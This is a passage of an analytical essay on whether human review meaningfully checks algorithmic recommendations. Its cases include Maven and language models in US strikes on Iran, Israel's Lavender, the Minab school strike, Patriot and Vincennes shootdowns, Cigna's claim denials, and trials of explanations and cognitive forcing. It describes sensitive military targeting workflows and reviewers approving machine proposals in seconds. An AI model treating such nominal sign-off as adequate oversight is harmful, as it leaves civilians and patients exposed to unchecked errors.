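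The rate of strikes does not show how long officers spent reviewing each target, because they can review targets well before a strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of sites they must not strike. A lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Maven helps identify targets both before and during a war. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but ten officers could have reviewed those targets over 50 working days, at two a day each, or approved most of them in a hurry the night before.

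Preparing targets long in advance carries its own risk, because a site can change between the review and the strike. Outdated intelligence appears to have contributed to the strike on a school in Minab on the first day. Even a carefully reviewed target needs to be checked again before the attack.

Review time probably shortens later in a campaign, when forces have used up the targets they prepared in advance. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that by July Admiral Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. According to Klare, Maven can process damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check such material, but gave no figures.

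The official position, as Cooper stated it in March 2026, is that people always make the final decision. The statement does not cover how long they take or how many proposals they reject. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Both sides accept that a person approves each strike. To show what that approval involves, the Pentagon could publish typical review times and the share of proposals that officers reject. It would also need to audit whether officers rejected the right ones.

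### What the language model does

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a separate product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the programme, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also search thousands of computer vision detections for patterns over time. An anonymous official quoted in Manson's book said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

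Accounts differ on whether the language model proposes targets. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One argues that Claude does not directly recommend targets but is a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts, some of which predate large language models. Both accounts could be accurate if "the system" means Maven as a whole. A week into the war, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

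By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes a declaration from a June court case in which the Pentagon's AI chief confirms that a government version of xAI's Grok is deployed in Maven for missions "including targeting".

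That phrase could cover anything from summarising a report to choosing which buildings an officer sees. An analyst who asks the model about one building and then opens the original imagery still decides what to investigate. But if the model selects which of Maven's many sources are relevant, it takes over part of the interpretation, as Davidovic fears. Public sources do not show how often officers use the model in either way.

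### Civilian deaths in Somalia

If Maven makes strikes safer for civilians, casualty records might show it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines whether they do in Somalia. The Intercept published the analysis in November with Airwars, which records civilian harm. Manson had reported that Maven's AI reached a Somali airbase in December 2017, so Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the results.

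| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes.

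Other changes at about the same time could each have increased civilian deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more.

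Nobody outside the US government knows which strikes used AI, and this is the most serious limit on the evidence. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number is classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is correct, but the data would look much the same if Maven had prevented some of the deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. The data also do not show that Maven caused the increase. Maven could have made each strike safer and still raised the total, because one of its purposes was to find more targets.

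The casualty figures are uncertain too. Airwars relies heavily on Somali media and social media, and it is often hard to tell who carried out a strike. The minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a lower estimate of 91 for all declared or likely US actions since 2007, so the analysis probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement. Official figures are not a good substitute. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that in early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths since 2007, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), so a study of later strikes would have even less data.

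Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander drew the wrong conclusion from its presence.

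### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military used two systems in Gaza. The Gospel directs analysts to buildings and other objects that may have a military use, and Lavender deals with people. The most detailed account is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which draws on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on their similarity to known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. People above a threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the system had marked 37,000 people.

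According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had marked about 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt its results without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, identified only as B., described spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant to confirm that the target was a man. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could reveal a mistake only when Lavender had marked a woman.

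If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people. The true number could be higher. B. said that on days with too few targets the army lowered the threshold, which adds people who resemble known militants less closely. A sample taken at one threshold therefore does not reliably show the error rate at another. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. Another source said that the data used to train Lavender included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. The number of marked people who were later attacked is not public.

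RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes such hurried checks to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tiredness. The testimony suggests that policy was also a major cause, because the army had decided how many errors to accept and brief reviews followed from that decision. The officers knew that about one result in ten was wrong. One said, "Mistakes were treated statistically," and another argued that a junior militant was not worth the time needed to verify the information.

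The arrangement partly resembles Santoro's proposal that commanders choose a rule beforehand and operators stop second-guessing individual cases. Whoever set Lavender's threshold had considerable control over how many people it marked, while an officer with 20 seconds per case had almost no control over any single one. But Santoro wanted commanders to weigh the two kinds of error in advance, whereas B. described a threshold that moved with the daily demand for targets.

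The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. Under the procedure described in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026), an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the Gospel, and a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the only basis for identifying them as a target. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides on each strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

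The denial mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Officers under pressure may skip required checks, but that does not fully explain the difference between the accounts, because the officers said that the army itself had dropped the requirement. Evidence that does not depend on the six officers comes from a 2023 lecture, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained. In it, the head of a military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and set a threshold. That sounds more like the officers' description of Lavender than like a simple database. But the speaker was discussing an operation in 2021 and stressed that people make the decisions, so the lecture does not show how carefully officers checked targets after October 2023.

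Later reporting has focused more on the risks that commanders accepted. In December 2024 the New York Times reported on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets, according to Country News. According to Ynetnews's summary of the report, the Israeli army had used up its pre-war list of targets within days and then relied heavily on AI. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* adds that mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently acted within the law.

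The limit of 20 concerns civilians near a target, whereas Lavender's 10% concerns whether the target was a militant. Both can affect the same strike, because an officer who weighs a militant's death against the danger to the family next door takes the label as given. If the label is wrong, the strike has no military benefit to weigh against the civilian deaths, however carefully the officer estimates them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A record of individual approvals can give that impression if each approval rests on a label that nobody checked.

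Ukraine's Delta is best known as a shared digital map that shows troops where enemy and friendly forces are. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with the Gospel and Lavender because all three combine intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, though they note substantial differences. A reviewer of Lavender's results depends far more on the underlying data than a user of Delta does, because a drone crew can often confirm that a tank is where the map shows it, but nobody can confirm from the air that a man belongs to an armed group.

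### The case for these systems

Supporters argue that AI gives officers better information and more time to think. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, an analyst who spends 100 hours on ten targets has 18 minutes to analyse each. If software cut the collecting to 50 hours, the analyst could spend five hours analysing each target. But if headquarters then asked for 19 targets in the same 100 hours, collecting would take 95 of them and leave about 16 minutes of analysis per target, slightly less than before.

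CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its supporting figures cover speed and staffing, not errors. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians, but there are no public data to test that claim either. The claim that Maven reduces clerical errors is more convincing. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error, from collecting data to matching weapons to targets and obtaining permission. Software that passes coordinates directly from one step to the next prevents copying errors, though not errors in the original coordinates.

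Military staff have also made deadly mistakes without these systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. B., the officer who described the 20-second checks, trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Anger and grief can distort judgement, but B. also said that the machine's coldness "made it easier", which could mean that it removed a reason to hesitate.

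Whether armed forces get the benefits depends partly on what they ask developers to improve. According to Probasco, the general who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they do not get them. Lewis thinks the greatest risk, whether a person or a machine made the decision, is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Maven can already store damage assessments from strikes. If the military also stored what it later learned about civilian deaths and what the officer saw before approving each strike, it could find out which mistakes a reviewer had a real chance to catch.

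## Investigations of decisions that went wrong

An investigation of a single strike can sometimes show why an officer approved it, which casualty statistics cannot do. Investigators may be able to question the people involved and recover what was on their screens. They can also trace how several failures combined, including small ones that would have been harmless alone.

Investigations of failures cannot show how often failures occur, because people rarely investigate decisions that turn out well. If reviewers trusted a system without checking it in nine out of ten accidents, but did the same in nine out of ten successful decisions, the accidents would be no evidence that such trust makes mistakes more likely. Failures that attract little publicity, such as a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse, may also never be investigated.

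### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), in a building that had once been part of the base. At least two missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Most public information about the American decision comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

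Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) of later images found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

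In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who later planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had also not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data.

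Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. According to a letter to the defence secretary, published by Senator Tim Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each review apparently started from the same wrong record. Reviewers could have found independent evidence by checking the school's website.

Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven's output included it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes, where it had once taken hours. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault left less time for further confirmation.

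The military has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command used this procedure.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have spotted the school. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and such teams across the Defense Department had lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. None of them reviewed the site before the strike. A full team might still have missed the mistake among more than 1,000 targets, but it would have had reason to examine a school next to a military base.

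On the morning of the strike, teachers learned that the war had begun and called parents to collect their children. Many parents said they had half an hour or less. Airwars (2026) quotes an injured teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), the investigators found that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved.

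Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a toll of 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers, replacing an earlier figure of 168. Some early reports gave higher tolls. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites Iranian authorities for a toll of at least 175, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

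### What users expected Maven to notice

Officials told Bloomberg that some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. Torpey adds that it is unclear why they expected this. If they saw no warning about the school and therefore assumed that its record was sound, they made an error of omission.

The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets depend on stale records. If the software flags nine of them and nothing else, only one of the 991 unflagged targets depends on stale records. If the software does not check for stale records, all 1,000 targets are unflagged, including the ten that depend on them. An officer looking at a single unflagged target sees the same screen in both cases, so has to know what the software checks for.

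The same officer could also make an error of commission by approving the site because Maven recommended it. The two mistakes reinforce each other, since an officer who believes the system has already checked the evidence is more likely to trust its recommendation.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data. If so, the users thought the system was checking the records, while Palantir thought that was the users' job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out this kind of misunderstanding.

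CNN's reporting suggests a different failure. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Zachary Cohen reports that critical databases did contain warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The New Arab places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.

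In CNN's account, commanders bypassed the warnings, which is a decision to accept a risk rather than an error of omission. The two accounts may concern different people. Commanders could have dismissed the warnings early on, and staff who later worked in Maven might never have seen them, though no public source establishes this sequence. The difference affects what would prevent another such strike, because a better alert helps officers who rely on alerts but does little if their superiors can dismiss it to save time.

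### Competing explanations for the strike

Early accounts of the Minab school strike blamed people. In March, officials familiar with the military's preliminary findings said that Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The investigators had considered whether AI was responsible. According to Natali Gbele's legal analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), they instead described a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime".

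Former military officials gave a similar explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. People would normally recheck such a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but unless they compared new images with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the label. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

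Gbele objects that human error cannot be neatly separated from software that influences what officers examine and how much they trust an old record.

Bloomberg's investigation in September partly supports both explanations. Its sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and over-reliance on Maven. The site was mislabeled before Central Command began using Maven, so the software did not create the error, and an older process might also have put the site on the list. But a slower process would probably have produced fewer targets for the first day and left more time to check each one, though the public evidence doesn't show whether that would have saved the school.

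Officials who blame Maven deflect criticism from the military's own records, and Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The company was therefore able to build such a check fairly quickly, but this does not establish that the check would have flagged the school.

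The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

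The mission also concluded that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Most accounts based on American officials do not mention this. If the mission is right, the officers had a more specific reason to attack than the old label, though the label may have made a report about a commander easier to believe. The mission used satellite images, videos, an analysis of the weapons, official Iranian statements and interviews with 73 people. These sources provide strong evidence about the building and the missiles, but weaker evidence about what American officers knew.

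Only the Pentagon's own report is likely to settle that question. The investigating officer submitted an initial version to Central Command in April. By early July, no one had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency to carry out the detailed review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the internal investigation had replaced that review. Other sources said that Central Command had shared what it learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

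In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). On 23 October it was still unpublished and had no release date (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person could have made the final decision under any of these explanations.

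### Patriot crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air defence system faced wrong classifications with far less time to check them. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence and shot down the aircraft, killing both airmen.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but received no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had poor information about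 other air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

Each failure removed a chance to correct another. A narrower definition might have prevented the wrong label, and a working identification signal or a fuller picture of the traffic could have shown that it was wrong. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the label had been right.

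On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired without a separate order. The commander was therefore on the loop, but apparently did not realise that making the launchers ready would cause the system to fire.

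In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the failure occurred, which few accident investigations can provide. Two of 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, and about 1 in 20,000 sorties ended in such a loss. The sortie rate might reassure a pilot, but a Patriot commander should worry about the 18%, because it suggests how often an order to fire was wrong, though two incidents are too few for a precise rate.

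### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had correct data but believed that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation and obtained the recordings of the ship's Aegis combat system. They showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, although members of the crew had reported that it was descending and gaining speed. Fogarty attributed the difference partly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect.

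The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator had picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there, which led to the F-14 label. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after he learned of the possible threat.

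The crew misread or misreported the system's data, and the design of the displays made this easier. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings. Calling the crew's error algorithm aversion would be misleading, because they did not consider the data and decide that their own judgement was better.

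Fisher and Kingma (2001) note in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* that the combat system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to another aircraft, which was descending. Someone who asked about the old number could therefore have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the crew was less at fault than Fogarty's account implies, because the system caused part of the confusion.

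The Vincennes and Patriot crews needed a quick way to check one piece of information against another, such as a clear display of altitude for the Vincennes or a working link to other air defence units for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A general instruction to trust the machine would have helped on the Vincennes but not in the Patriot batteries, where crews already trusted it too much, while an instruction to be sceptical would have helped the Patriot crews but not the Vincennes.

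### Cigna's claim reviews

Military crews had minutes or less to decide because they believed they were under attack. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reviewed claims even faster, although no emergency required it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx that compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna considers appropriate for it. If the test or treatment claimed is not on the list, the software flags the claim for denial, and a doctor signs off.

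Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters the doctors could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

A doctor had to act before Cigna issued a denial, which formally put a human in the loop. But nobody can assess a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor could hardly have caught a wrong denial. Cigna had in effect made the decision earlier, when it chose which treatments to list for each diagnosis.

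The speed of review does not show how many denials were wrong. If the list was accurate, most may have been right. Cigna also had little chance of learning about mistakes from appeals, because it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to a company document the reporters obtained. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. An outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary, but only after about seven months.

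Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software that does not use AI and that it helps the company pay doctors faster for common, relatively low-cost procedures. It added that the reviews take place after treatment and therefore do not deny anyone care. This answers the charge that PxDx prevents treatment, but a patient may still receive the bill, as van Terheyden did. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to human control, because a recommendation that nobody reads is unchecked either way.

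Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the patients' allegations were true.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals had 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for the first round and used an algorithm to decide which staff should receive them. The list included only seven of about 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in training, although many of the 1,300 treated Covid patients in person. In a letter to Stanford's leaders, the chief residents complained that the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since the start of the pandemic.

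Guo and Hao (2020) obtained Stanford's vaccine formula and described it in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors*. It used no machine learning. Staff earned points for their age, for the rate of infection in their job and department, and for factors in California's public health guidelines. The formula did not directly count contact with Covid patients. People over 65 or under 25 received extra points, but most residents fall between those ages. Residents also rotate between departments and, according to their letter, had no assigned location to enter into the formula.

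Each rule was plausible, since older people face more danger from Covid and some departments have more infections than others. The mistake came from the rules' combined effect on one group. A manager who checked individual entries might have noticed nothing wrong, because a low score was correct under the formula for a 30-year-old without a fixed department. The problem was obvious only to someone who counted how many people from each group were on the list.

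Case-by-case review is a poor way to find this kind of error. The residents found it because they could compare their results with each other's and with those of colleagues in other jobs. They protested, and Stanford apologised and promised to revise the plan. Patients whose insurer denies a claim, or families living near a mislabelled building, usually have no such way to discover a pattern before it harms them.

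Stanford's leaders blamed the algorithm, but the residents disputed this in a letter. They understood that someone had identified the error on a Tuesday and that the leaders had decided not to correct the list before releasing it on Thursday.

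## Tests of ways to improve human review

An investigation can show where a review failed, but not whether a different procedure would have prevented the failure. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who use a remedy with people who don't. In the simple model, a good remedy raises *d*, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, by enough to outweigh any rise in *r*, the share of right proposals they reject.

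### Explaining the advice

An explanation should let a reviewer check the reasoning behind an AI's advice. If a model diagnoses pneumonia because of something outside the lungs, a heatmap of the areas that influenced it ought to expose the mistake. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a model trained to be biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the participants also saw heatmaps.

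| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a full recovery is very unlikely. Some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but a clinician had to work out what the highlighting meant.

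Heatmaps also add little when the AI's advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

A language model can explain its answers in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer, which was sometimes wrong, in one of three formats.

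| Format | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often as when they saw the diagnosis alone. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage disappeared in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. However, format could make the least difference in those cases, and step-by-step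 reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

The ranked list is more worrying because Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diagnoses makes people less likely to think of a sixth, even though doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. Both longer formats also take more time to read, at about 200 words compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone.

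Designers can also leave out the recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased system recommended an answer, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only added a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. But a flag may also help less than a recommendation when the system is right.

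### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer should be harder to sway. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the doctor's. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 gave theirs first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

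The doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they judged the case before seeing the AI's output, and 85% when they saw the output first. Chance could explain the difference between the two orders, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's output first did 8.9 points better (confidence interval 1 to 16). The trial therefore does not support having doctors judge first to raise average accuracy. The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors gained by relying on it.

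The trial did not isolate whether judging first protects doctors against wrong advice. Among doctors who judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12. The procedure took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half without the six participants who had not followed instructions. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on measures against anchoring, also identifies time as the obstacle. Because the procedure records the doctor's first answer, a hospital can calculate relative self-reliance.

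The AI was also prone to anchoring. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the doctor's answer was already in the conversation, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard that answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that this influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. A second opinion that copies the first is of little use, but software can easily avoid this by producing and storing its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

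### Forcing people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to reason. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. In it, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first.

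| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people avoided, though they still did far worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the advice was right three-quarters of the time, the averages imply that people given correct advice found the ingredient about 72% of the time when the advice appeared at once and 67% of the time with forcing. These figures are rough, but they fit the break-even calculation. If forcing had the same benefit when the AI was wrong and the same harm when it was right, using it with a system that is wrong only 5% of the time would lower accuracy by almost four points.

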